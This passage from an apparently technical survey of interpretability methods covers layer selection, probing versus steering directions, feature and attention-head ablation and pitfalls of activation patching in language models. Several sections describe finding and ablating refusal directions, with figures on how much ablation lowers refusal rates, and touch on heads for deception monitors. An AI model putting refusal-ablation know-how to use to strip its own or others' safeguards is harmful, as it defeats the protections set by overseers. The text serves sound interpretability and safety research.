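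Changing the intervention moved the selected layer further than changing the selection method. On average across the same seven models, selecting by behaviour and selecting by cosine gave layers 0.4 apart, while changing the intervention moved the layer selected by cosine by 4.1. The two methods agreed less closely under the second intervention. In six models with both results, the difference between their selected layers ranged from zero in Qwen2.5-72B to nine in Llama-3.1-70B.

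Both methods test interventions, and both exclude the last fifth of the layers and any direction that strongly disturbs the output for harmless requests. Their agreement shows that an intervention's effect on later hidden states can often stand in for its effect on the text. It does not support the cosine distance profiles of earlier sections, which involve no intervention and would often have pointed to other layers. Siu and colleagues observe that many of the chosen layers lie where the averages of the two classes are almost parallel, which means that the cosine distance between them is small.

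Scoring by hidden states has a practical advantage when the output is uninformative. In one test, a system prompt made six models refuse everything, so their replies no longer distinguished harmful from harmless requests. When the prompt affected only the examples used for selection, the cosine method still chose its original layer and position in 10 of 12 cases.

The cosine method can also give misleading results. In Llama-3.1-70B, the similarity scores for four of the five token positions peaked between layers 25 and 35, but the score for the last token rose sharply after those layers. Siu and colleagues explain that this token directly precedes the answer, so a change there can alter later hidden states without affecting whether the model refuses. They added a rule that discards such late candidates. In Gemma-2-27B, the cosine method chose layer 0, where the direction induced refusals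 for only about 2% of harmless requests. The search by behaviour returned no layer because no candidate met its thresholds.

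## Interventions on directions, features and attention heads

Two researchers who agree on a layer can still pick out very different directions for the same concept, because a hidden state has thousands of dimensions. The best direction for reading the concept may also be a poor one for changing it.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met this problem before interpretability researchers did. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, discuss classifiers that predict a person's mental state from many channels of brain measurements. Researchers often assumed that a channel with a large classifier weight picks up the activity of interest. A two-channel example shows why this can be wrong. The first channel records the signal s plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and the second records only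 the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). The second channel gets as much weight as the first, although it contains no signal. Haufe and colleagues call such a weight vector a filter, because it extracts the signal. The pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the measurements, is (1, 0) here.

If these two channels were the dimensions of a hidden state, the filter would be a clumsy steering vector. Adding the pattern (1, 0) raises s by 1 and leaves d alone. The disturbance has the pattern (1, 1), and

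(1, −1) = 2 × (1, 0) − 1 × (1, 1)

so adding the filter raises s by 2 and also lowers d by 1. Reading with the pattern has the opposite fault, because its score is x₁, which mixes the signal with the disturbance.

For two classes of texts, the filter is the Fisher discriminant, w = Σ⁻¹δ, and the pattern is the mean difference δ. In another example from the same paper, the class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), the within-class variances are 1.02 and 0.15, and the covariance between the dimensions is −0.30. The mean difference is (3, 0), but the Fisher discriminant points along (1, 2), 63 degrees away. It gives twice as much weight to the second dimension, where the class averages are equal, because that dimension helps cancel the noise in the first. By the earlier formulas, a probe along the mean difference labels 93% of texts correctly, and one along the Fisher discriminant labels 99%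 correctly.

To turn a filter into a pattern, Haufe and colleagues multiply it by the total covariance T = Σ + ¼δδᵀ. For the Fisher discriminant this gives

Tw = (Σ + ¼δδᵀ) Σ⁻¹δ = (1 + D²/4) δ

which is the mean difference again, up to a scale factor. The two vectors point the same way only in special cases, for example when the texts of each class scatter equally in all directions.

The mean difference may still be the wrong vector for steering. If the harmful requests in a contrast set are also more informal than the harmless ones, the mean difference includes informality. The covariance also doesn't contain g, the sensitivity of the output to each dimension. There is even an argument for steering with the probe's filter. If the later layers extract the concept as well as a linear readout can, g points along the filter, and a push along the filter moves the output further than an equally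 long push along the mean difference.

### A geometry in which reading and steering agree

The angle between a filter and a pattern depends on the coordinates. Whitening, a change of coordinates that turns each class into a round cloud, makes the two vectors identical, as shown in the derivation of the best probe.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) proposed a geometry with a similar purpose, but they built it on the model's output. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the construction. The model scores each token y after a context x by the inner product λ(x) · γ(y), where λ(x) represents the context and γ(y) represents the token. Now choose any invertible matrix A and any constant vector c, and replace the two by

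ℓ(x) = A⁻ᵀ λ(x)

r(y) = A (γ(y) − c)

The new inner product is λ(x) · γ(y) − λ(x) · c. The last term is the same for every token, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. Infinitely many coordinate systems therefore give the same model output, and the cosine between a reading direction and a steering direction can differ between them.

Park and colleagues choose coordinates in which concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender, are perpendicular. They call the inner product in these coordinates the causal inner product. With it, the same vector can be used to both read and steer a concept, and moving along one concept's direction should not change the probabilities of unrelated attributes.

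The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) credits this work with giving such directions a clear causal interpretation. That is reasonable for the vector that directly produces the token scores. In the middle of the network, the output's sensitivity depends on all the later layers and changes from one input to the next, so it is much less clear that a single change of coordinates could make the directions for reading a concept match those for steering it.

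*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the claim "models represent concepts linearly" covers a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. On that view, one can't say whether a probe and a steering vector are "the same direction" until one specifies the geometry. But steering a model still requires adding a particular vector to its hidden state, and experiments can test which vector works best.

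### From the probe to the mean difference

In an early study, *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on simple true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in. They then added each probe's direction to the hidden states of two Llama 2 models that were labelling Spanish–English translations as true or false. On their scale, an effect of 0 means the labels didn't change, and 1 means the model labelled false statements as true with as much confidence as it had in true ones, or the reverse.

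The mean difference did better than the alternatives in seven of eight conditions, although all the probes classified the translations about equally well. The size of its lead depended on the model. Averaged over the four training sets of factual statements and both directions of change, the effects were:

| Model | Logistic regression probe | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.24 | 0.72 |
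| Llama-2-70B | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Part of the gap in the smaller model may come from differences in the strength of the push. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it changed the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. If the probe is at an angle θ to the mean difference δ, the push has length ‖δ‖ cos θ. At 60 degrees, the push is half as long as one along the mean difference itself.

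The vector for the mean difference between likely and unlikely text had an effect of 0.70 when used to make the smaller model treat false statements as true, but as a truth probe it did worse than chance on some datasets. True statements in the translation test were nearly always the more probable ones, so pushing the model towards probable text could look the same as pushing it towards truth.

Sadeghi and Becker made a comparison that controls for strength. In place of two fixed vectors, they used a continuous family:

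w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ δ, rescaled to length 1

With a small λ, the vector takes the covariance into account, as the Fisher discriminant does. As λ grows, it turns towards the mean difference. The researchers used each vector in the family both as a probe and as a steering vector. They measured the side effect of steering as the change in the model's next-token probabilities on 200 neutral sentences, and compared the vectors at strengths that produced the same side effect.

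For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the log-likelihood of the correct answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive against negative words after the phrase "Overall, the experience was". At the main layer of each of three models, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The directions that steered best were much closer to the mean difference, with λ between 10 and 316 times the average variance per dimension.

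The researchers then repeated the comparison at ten depths, for both concepts and all three models. In 59 of the 60 combinations, steering favoured vectors nearer the mean difference than probing did. They compared the whole range of λ within one standard error of the best value for each use, so a slight shift of a single peak would not have counted. In 55 of the 59 cases, the two ranges didn't overlap.

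Ten of the 60 combinations, including the one exception, provide little evidence about steering because the mean difference changed the measure by less than 0.05, compared with 0.3 to 0.8 at the main layers. Most of the ten involved truthfulness in the earliest or late layers. In layer 28 of the Llama model, for example, the best probe for truthfulness had an AUROC of 0.937, but the mean difference had a steering effect of only 0.011. In layer 10, the AUROC was 0.946 and the steering effect was 0.455.

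The exact optimum is much less certain than the general tendency. In the main experiment, the sentiment probe read up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. The researchers repeated the experiment with the same texts for probing and steering, and made a similar change for truthfulness. The table shows the steering effect as a multiple of the mean difference's effect. "Near the probe" means that λ equals the average variance, and "best vector" is the one that did best on separate data.

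| Concept and model | Near the probe | Near the probe, same texts | Best vector | Best vector, same texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

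An intermediate vector steered sentiment 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference when the texts were different, but in two of the models this advantage disappeared when the texts were the same. In Gemma, changing the texts made the vector near the probe work better than the mean difference for truthfulness, mainly because the mean difference lost two thirds of its effect. Rotating the hidden state towards the vector instead of adding the vector also moved the optimum.

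We should expect this instability. For a small push v, the effect is about g · v. The side effect grows with the square of the push and is proportional to vᵀFv, where the matrix F records how strongly predictions on neutral text respond to pushes in each direction. If F has an inverse, the vector with the largest effect for a given side effect is

v = F⁻¹ g

This formula has the same form as the Fisher discriminant Σ⁻¹δ, with the sensitivity in place of the mean difference and side effects in place of within-class scatter. The best steering vector therefore depends on the later layers, the prompt and the neutral text. The formula does not imply that this vector lies near the mean difference, so the pattern in the 59 cases is empirical and could fail for other concepts.

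Sadeghi and Becker tested a simple explanation for the regularity, in which only the part of a push along the mean difference affects behaviour. Near the best probe, the vectors had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the limit on side effects allowed them to push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. The explanation correctly predicted the region where steering worked best in all six main combinations. But in Gemma, it predicted about half the measured effect near the probe, so other parts of the push must have mattered there.

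A third concept, "unknown", fits the pattern less well. The researchers steered the models towards it using the mean difference between questions for which none of the model's six answers was correct and questions with at least one correct answer. Steering with the probe instead increased abstentions on uncertain wrong answers 73% to 100% as much as the mean difference did. For some concepts, then, one vector may work reasonably well for both detection and steering.

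Two models can also seem to share more of a concept when we read it with a probe than when we try to change it by steering. To carry a steering vector from model A to model B, the researchers multiplied it by a matrix that maps A's hidden states to B's. For a probe, they used the transpose of the matrix that maps B's hidden states to A's, so that the probe would give the same scores as before. For truthfulness and sentiment, transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of B's own probe. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, and in 11 of 12 comparisons they kept a smaller share than the probes did. Some of that loss may come from the maps, which fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text. By the thresholds the researchers had set in advance, nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive.

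### Removing a direction

The difference between filter and pattern also matters for ablation. In the example with the averages (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), ablating the mean difference removes the first dimension. No linear probe can then separate the classes, because their averages are the same in the second dimension. Ablating the Fisher discriminant instead leaves a gap of (2.4, −1.2) between the class averages, and a new probe can still label 90% of the texts correctly.

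Removing the direction of the mean difference between two classes makes their average activations identical on the texts used to compute it, but removing a probe's direction usually leaves some difference between them. If ablating the probe's direction doesn't change the model's behaviour, the model may be using the part of the concept that remains.

An independent researcher's small test of refusal and sycophancy in four model families gives mixed support to this reasoning. In Llama 3, ablating the mean difference reduced sycophancy, while ablating the direction of a logistic regression probe had no clear effect, although both directions detected sycophancy well. In Gemma 2, ablating the probe's direction reduced refusals, but ablating the mean difference raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. The researcher then removed the direction of greatest within-class variation, a partial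 form of whitening, and recomputed the mean difference. Ablating the new vector lowered refusals by 17 points.

The proposed explanation is that the plain mean difference mostly captured a confound, such as formality or sentence length, so removing it left the concept largely intact. This explanation is incomplete, because removing the mean difference also removes the concept's contribution to the gap between the averages. The failure probably had another cause too. The direction may not have fitted the test prompts or the other token positions, or setting the component to zero may have moved harmful requests to a point that the later layers still process as harmful.

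The researcher recommends comparing the plain and whitened vectors, and using the whitened one if their cosine similarity is below 0.80. This is a suggestion for further tests, because the researcher studied only two concepts and chose the threshold on the same data. The results do show that the mean difference is not always the safe choice.

### Features behind a truth probe

A direction is often a mixture of simpler features, so researchers can also ask which of those features matter. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates a hidden state as a sum of feature directions dᵢ, each multiplied by the feature's activation fᵢ, which is zero for most features on any given text:

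h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Tiwari and colleagues used an SAE with 16,384 features. Their truth probe, at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98 while the model followed an instruction to judge the statements incorrectly. The features most aligned with the probe and those to which the True/False answer was most sensitive overlapped by about 12%, whether the researchers compared the top 16, 100 or 200.

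The ablation results are weaker than the 27% of flipped answers mentioned earlier suggests. That figure comes from removing 54 features that both rankings shared. Removing 16 shared features flipped 12% to 13% of answers, compared with 6% for features that appeared only in the probe's ranking. In a stricter test, the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested their removal on the other half. Removing the shared features then flipped 12% of answers, and removing the probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

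The low overlap also has a partly technical explanation. Removing feature i changes the probe's score and the model's output by about

change in probe score = −fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

change in output = −fᵢ (g · dᵢ)

One ranking used only the size of w · dᵢ and the other only the size of g · dᵢ. Neither included the activation fᵢ, so a feature that is almost never active could rank near the top of both. When the researchers also took activations into account and selected the 16 features that contributed most to the probe's score, the result changed considerably:

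| What they removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| 16 features from both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features to which the answer is most sensitive | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

The features that contributed most to the probe's score affected behaviour almost as much as the probe's whole direction. The features to which the answer was most sensitive affected behaviour no more than those most aligned with the probe. So the experiment shows that neither the probe's weights nor the output's sensitivity is enough to find the features that affect behaviour, not that the probe reads mostly irrelevant features.

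The concept these features represent is also uncertain. In a run with 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features clearly support the answer "True", but removing them did not make the model more honest.

The features that matter most to a probe depend partly on its training settings, and they can change even when its accuracy barely changes. Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic regression probes with different penalties on large weights, and all of them were 98% to 100% accurate on the training data. As the penalty increased, the probes shared fewer of their top 30 features with the probe trained without a penalty: about 23, then 18, then 4.

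### Attention heads that encode a concept and heads that change the answer

Different measures can pick out the same layers but almost entirely different attention heads. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) studied seven relations between words, including antonym, synonym, and cause and effect. Each prompt gave examples of one relation, such as "hot → cold" and "big → small", followed by a new word. The prompts came in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice.

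The researchers scored every attention head in four models in two ways. The RSA score was high if the head's outputs were similar for prompts with the same relation, regardless of the prompts' format. For the patching score, they corrupted the examples in a prompt, as in "house → cold", and replaced the head's output with its average output on intact prompts. The score was the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer.

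The table shows how many heads appeared near the top of both rankings. The chance values follow from the number of heads in each model.

| Model | Shared heads in the top 20 | Expected by chance | Shared heads in the top 100 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 0.4 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0 | 0.1 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 0.5 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | 0.1 | 13 | 2 |

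The rankings have very little in common at the top, but their top 100 heads overlap about three to seven times as much as would be expected by chance. Most heads had patching scores close to zero, so the order further down the patching ranking may be partly noise.

However, when the researchers averaged each score over all the heads in a layer, the two layer profiles looked similar. If one head in a layer has a high RSA score and another has a high patching score, both profiles rise at that layer. A researcher who saw only the profiles might treat them as independent evidence that the model represents and uses the relation in the same place. That would be roughly right for layers, but ablating the heads with the highest RSA scores would mostly miss the heads with the largest patching effects.

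The difference between the two sets of heads also showed up in steering. The researchers added up the outputs of the top heads in each ranking. They call the sum a function vector if the heads come from patching and a concept vector if they come from RSA. Then they gave the models ambiguous prompts, in which some examples were antonyms and others were French translations, and added the vector for "antonym". In Llama-3.1-70B, these were the largest changes in next-token probability for the word "salty":

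| Format the vector came from | Function vector (patching) | Concept vector (RSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector encoded the answer format as well as the relation, so a vector taken from multiple-choice prompts made the model start a multiple-choice answer. The concept vector produced the antonym in both cases. Across the relations and models, function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched, and concept vectors were more consistent when the formats differed.

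These results make it hard to say that only the patching heads are causal, because heads with low patching scores can still change the answer when their combined output is added to the hidden state. But in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) found that concept vectors in Llama models worked best at ten times their natural size, while function vectors needed no scaling. They also found that concept vectors sometimes represented the right relation when the model gave a wrong answer. The RSA heads may therefore encode information that normally has only a weak influence on the next token.

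It is unclear how far this carries over to safety. Patching scores are easy to compute for relations such as antonym, which have a correct one-word answer, but deception and harmfulness have no such answer. If the same split exists for deception, the heads with the highest RSA scores would be the natural choice for a monitor that has to work across many prompt formats, and those with the highest patching scores would be the first to try when changing the model's behaviour.

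## How far intervention results can be trusted

An intervention puts the model into a state that the researcher has chosen, so the measured effect depends on that choice as well as on the model. Researchers nonetheless often treat the causal effect as the measure that settles disputes over where a concept is located, because distances and probe scores don't reflect what the later layers do.

A small detail of the code can change which attention heads appear important. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program for ablating single attention heads in GPT-2 small. The program set part of the attention block's output to zero after an output matrix had already mixed the heads together, so it removed a slice of every head's contribution instead of one head. Huang compared it with a corrected version on a task that requires repeating a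 four-word sequence. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

### What replaces the original activation

A component's output on a prompt is its average over some reference prompts plus its deviation from that average. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out that zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Resample ablation inserts the output from another prompt, which keeps the average but replaces the deviation with that of the other prompt.

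Suppose a head's output along some direction is 10.5 for harmful requests and 9.5 for harmless ones, with an average of 10. On a harmful request, mean ablation changes the output by 0.5 and zero ablation changes it by 10.5. If later layers rely on that average of 10 for something unrelated, such as producing grammatical text, zero ablation can disrupt refusals even if the model never uses the head's information about harm.

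Mean ablation has the opposite weakness. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) considers it an advantage that mean and resample ablation preserve whatever is constant across the reference prompts. But if those prompts are all harmful requests, the average is 10.5, so the ablation preserves the harmfulness signal and the head appears to do nothing. In *Thinking Sparks!*, the practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The paper therefore uses zero ablation, but treats a large effect only as evidence that the model depends on the head in some way.

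Causal tracing, a form of patching often used to locate facts, adds random noise to the key words of a prompt and then restores one hidden state at a time. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared adding noise with swapping the key words for similar ones, such as "Eiffel Tower" for "Colosseum". When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the barely visible peak from swapping. But for some arithmetic tasks in another model, swapping gave the more concentrated result.

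Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use. In GPT-2 small, one attention head normally helps the model detect a repeated name. Under noise, its usual attention pattern largely disappeared, and patching made the head wrongly appear to hurt performance. They recommend swapping words instead of adding noise.

### The output score and the size of the push

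GPT-2 small got 99.5% of Huang's copying examples right, so ablating a head could make the model much less confident without changing many answers. On arithmetic it got 0% right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. The log-probability of the correct answer could still change on both tasks. Ablating one of the top five heads lowered it by 0.412 on average on new copying examples, compared with 0.051 for random heads from the same layers.

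Zhang and Nanda found that measuring effects by the probability of the correct answer can also miss components that work against that answer. If the altered prompt has already made the answer very unlikely, restoring such a component can hardly lower the answer's probability further. The difference between the scores of the right and wrong answers can still fall, which is one reason they prefer that measure.

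Steering also requires choosing how strongly to push. Suppose a push of strength s at layer 10 changes the output by 0.1s, while at layer 20 it does nothing up to s = 5 and changes the output by s − 5 beyond that. At strength 4, only steering at layer 10 has an effect, but at strength 10 the effect at layer 20 is five times as large. If harmful and harmless requests differ by only 2 along the steering direction, the strong response at layer 20 is weak evidence of how the model handles real requests.

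An intervention can influence behaviour through parts of a network that are inactive on natural hidden states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls these parts hidden pathways. One safeguard it describes is to move the altered state to a weighted average of natural states from the intended class. Sadeghi and Becker compared steering vectors at a fixed level of side effect, which is fairer but doesn't guarantee that the resulting states are natural. Results from the concept vectors that worked best at ten times their natural size are especially suspect.

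Noise has a strength as well, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the success of noise-based patching is highly sensitive to it.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Ablation tests necessity, or whether the behaviour fails without a component. Steering tests a form of sufficiency, or whether adding a direction is enough to produce the behaviour. Suppose that components A and B are both active on harmful requests and inactive on harmless ones:

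| How later layers decide | Ablate A on a harmful request | Activate A on a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse if A or B is active | Still refuses | Refuses |
| Refuse only if both are active | Stops refusing | Does not refuse |

A carries the concept in both models, but ablation does not reveal this in the first model, and steering does not reveal it in the second. Qwen3-VL-8B resembles the second model, because ablating a direction at layer 8 had a large effect and amplifying the same direction had almost none.

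Barez and colleagues define sufficiency more strictly:

necessity = 1 − (performance with the component ablated / normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with everything else replaced / normal performance

Steering leaves the rest of the model in place, so when it works, it shows only that the direction is sufficient in combination with everything else. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) makes the same point about patching attention heads, where recovering the answer doesn't prove that the patched heads could produce it alone. Barez and colleagues say that strict necessity and sufficiency are both hard to achieve because many behaviours rely on redundant pathways.

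A component can also be necessary for nearly everything the model does. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for the attention heads and MLPs that matter most for each of six tasks in five models. For most tasks, ablating them did more damage than ablating the same number and type of random components. But with one search method, ablating a task's own components lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating those found for other tasks. With another, the difference was 5.4 points. The conclusion held when they used mean ablation instead of zero ablation.

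Refusal may have the same problem. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) found that removing the directions associated with one behaviour in a synthetic refusal dataset often affected other behaviours about as much. A fall in refusals after an ablation is therefore weak evidence for a "refusal layer" unless the researcher checks what else the ablation damages. Huang ran such a check on the five copying heads. Ablating them damaged copying more than arithmetic, but not clearly more than ablating random heads did (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger rerun).

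### When later layers undo the change

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026, *Stories in Space*) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rate how happy, sad or frightening a story was after each sentence. Linear probes at layer 9 predicted these ratings well, but adding a probe's direction at a single layer was ineffective. The researchers attribute this to later layers correcting the change. Adding probe directions across seven layers did shift the ratings, as did adding the mean difference at just one layer.

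The success of the mean difference indicates that the model does use emotion at that layer, though a test of the probe's direction alone could have suggested otherwise. It is less certain that the probe's direction failed at one layer because later layers corrected the change. Seven additions accumulate in the residual stream, so their total push was probably larger than that of a single addition. The probe's direction may also have little influence on the output, as the comparison of filters and patterns showed.

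Tracking the shift through the later layers would help separate these explanations. If the shift shrinks, later layers are undoing it. If it persists and the output stays the same, the model is insensitive to that direction. In speech models, Bourrel and colleagues saw the shift shrink in a Wav2Vec2 run and persist without changing the output in a Whisper run.

Ablation can also trigger repair. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite earlier work in which normally inactive backup components took over when another component was ablated. The ablated component then looks unimportant even though the model uses it when it is present.

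### The gradient shortcut

Activation patching needs a separate run for every place in the network. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one run on each of the two prompts and one backward pass, which computes how sensitive the output is to each hidden state:

estimated effect = (clean state − corrupted state) · g

Here g is the sensitivity in the corrupted run. The estimate is accurate only if the output changes almost linearly with the hidden state. Suppose the probability of refusal follows an S-shaped logistic curve and rises from 0.25% to 99.75% as the hidden state moves 12 units. The slope at the starting point is about 0.25 percentage points per unit, so attribution patching predicts a rise of 3 points, while the actual rise is 99.5 points.

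In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching on selected layers of two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5. The worst errors in π0.5 came from instructions with reversed directions, such as "right" instead of "left". At four layers, attribution patching estimated an effect close to zero or slightly positive, while activation patching found a clearly negative one. Leaving out these instructions raised the rank correlation only from 0.10 to 0.25.

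The team also computed CKA between the hidden states for the original and altered instructions. In GR00T, reversing directions in the instructions had some of the largest estimated effects on the robot's actions but changed CKA comparatively little. Since attribution patching was reliable in that model, this is good evidence that a small change in the overall representation can have a large effect on actions.

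Gradient-based methods can also disagree with each other. When Li and Subramani applied two of them to the same task, the sets of components they identified had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 would mean identical sets. When one of these methods was applied to two different tasks, the overlap was 0.56. In this comparison, changing the method altered the set of components more than changing the task did.

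### Dormant pathways

Patching a single direction carries a risk that patching a whole hidden state does not. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate it with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden numbers:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The first number, h₁, varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second, h₂, is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero in normal use.

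Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0) from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The two runs differ along this direction because h₁ differs, and the patch spreads that difference over both h₁ and h₂. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly what input 5 gives, although the direction doesn't include h₃, the only number that normally carries the input to the output.

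Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. Their test sentences mention Mary and John and stop just before naming the person John gives something to, so the right answer is "Mary". They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. Earlier analysis had found no significant role for the MLP at layer 8. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means the average preference reversed.

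| What they patched | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Whole MLP state, layer 8 | −8% |
| Learned direction in that MLP | 46.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |

As in the toy network, removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the direction's effect, even though that part cannot affect the output by itself. The effect would have been almost invisible if measured by accuracy, because the learned direction in the MLP changed only 4.2% of answers.

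In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The toy network partly supports the first objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden axes turns the illusory direction into the faithful one, and vice versa. They answer that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the distinction between illusory and faithful directions depend on which units one regards as the natural parts of the network.

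### How training inflates an effect

In November 2026, Tanyel and Ayvaz, in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explained why a learned direction can do more than the whole state that contains it. Let Δ be the difference between the hidden states of the two runs. For small changes, patching the whole state has the effect g · Δ. Patching along a direction d of length 1 has the effect

(g · d)(d · Δ)

Added up over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects equal g · Δ. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others push the output back. The largest possible effect belongs to the direction halfway between g and Δ, and it is

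½ (g · Δ + ‖g‖ ‖Δ‖)

If the angle between g and Δ is 60 degrees, the halfway direction has 1.5 times the effect of the whole state. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle just before the output was about 80 degrees, which allows the halfway direction more than three times the effect of the whole state. At 90 degrees the whole state has no effect, but the halfway direction still does, much as in a dormant pathway.

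Training can steer the search towards this maximum. The usual DAS objective keeps rewarding a larger effect, and with it DAS reached 1.6 to 3 times the effect of the whole state just before the output, depending on the model. When the objective instead targeted the whole state's effect, DAS typically ended within 3% of that effect.

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared patching a learned direction with patching the whole state at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region across six small models. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, it changed the output even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, alone or in combination with another region. Most of these effects were small, but a map of learned effects would mark many places that the network appears not to use. At one word of a film review, patching the whole state had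 9% of the effect of replacing the entire review, while patching the learned direction had 86%.

These places were all in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had expected illusions to be less common. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) relies partly on that expectation to defend its own patching results. Its stronger defence is that it chooses subspaces for their independence from one another, not for their effect on the output.

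The same reasoning is reassuring for much of the work on harmfulness and refusal, which uses mean differences. Excluding one task, patching along the mean difference had 88% of the total effect of patching the whole hidden state, so the mean difference did not generally inflate the effect. However, this result is about patching, and adding a multiple of the mean difference can still push a hidden state beyond its natural range.

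### Editing facts where tracing did not find them

Causal tracing had suggested that language models retrieve facts in particular middle MLP layers, and researchers treated those layers as the natural place to edit a fact. Hase and colleagues tested that assumption in 2023 and found that the tracing results did not predict which layer was best to edit.

Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation for the mismatch. These edits make a rank-one change to a weight matrix, which alters its response to a single input direction. Patching along one direction is roughly equivalent, so an edit, like a patch, can work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact. A simpler explanation is that an edit only has to be sufficient to override the old answer, and many layers may allow that. The tracing peak was also less reliable than it looked, since it shrank considerably when Zhang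 and Nanda swapped words instead of adding noise.

Bahador (2025), in *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning*, argues that whether knowledge is localized or distributed depends on its type. In a GPT-2 model trained further on medical abstracts, patching the final output layer restored 100% of the preference for a correct definition, which Bahador reads as evidence that definitions are localized. But nothing follows the final output layer, so patching it restores the answer for any kind of knowledge. For associations between medical facts, the paper reports recoveries of 56% and 13.6% at two other layers, but recalculating them from the paper's own scores gives 70% and 86%. These results therefore provide little support for the proposed contrast between localized and distributed knowledge.

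### Tests with a known answer

A localization method is easiest to judge on a model where the right location is known. Some benchmarks, such as InterpBench, use models that researchers build or train to follow a known algorithm. The toy network of Makelov and colleagues is a minimal case. Patching h₃ and patching the illusory direction change its output equally, so scoring by the size of the behavioural effect cannot identify the right one.

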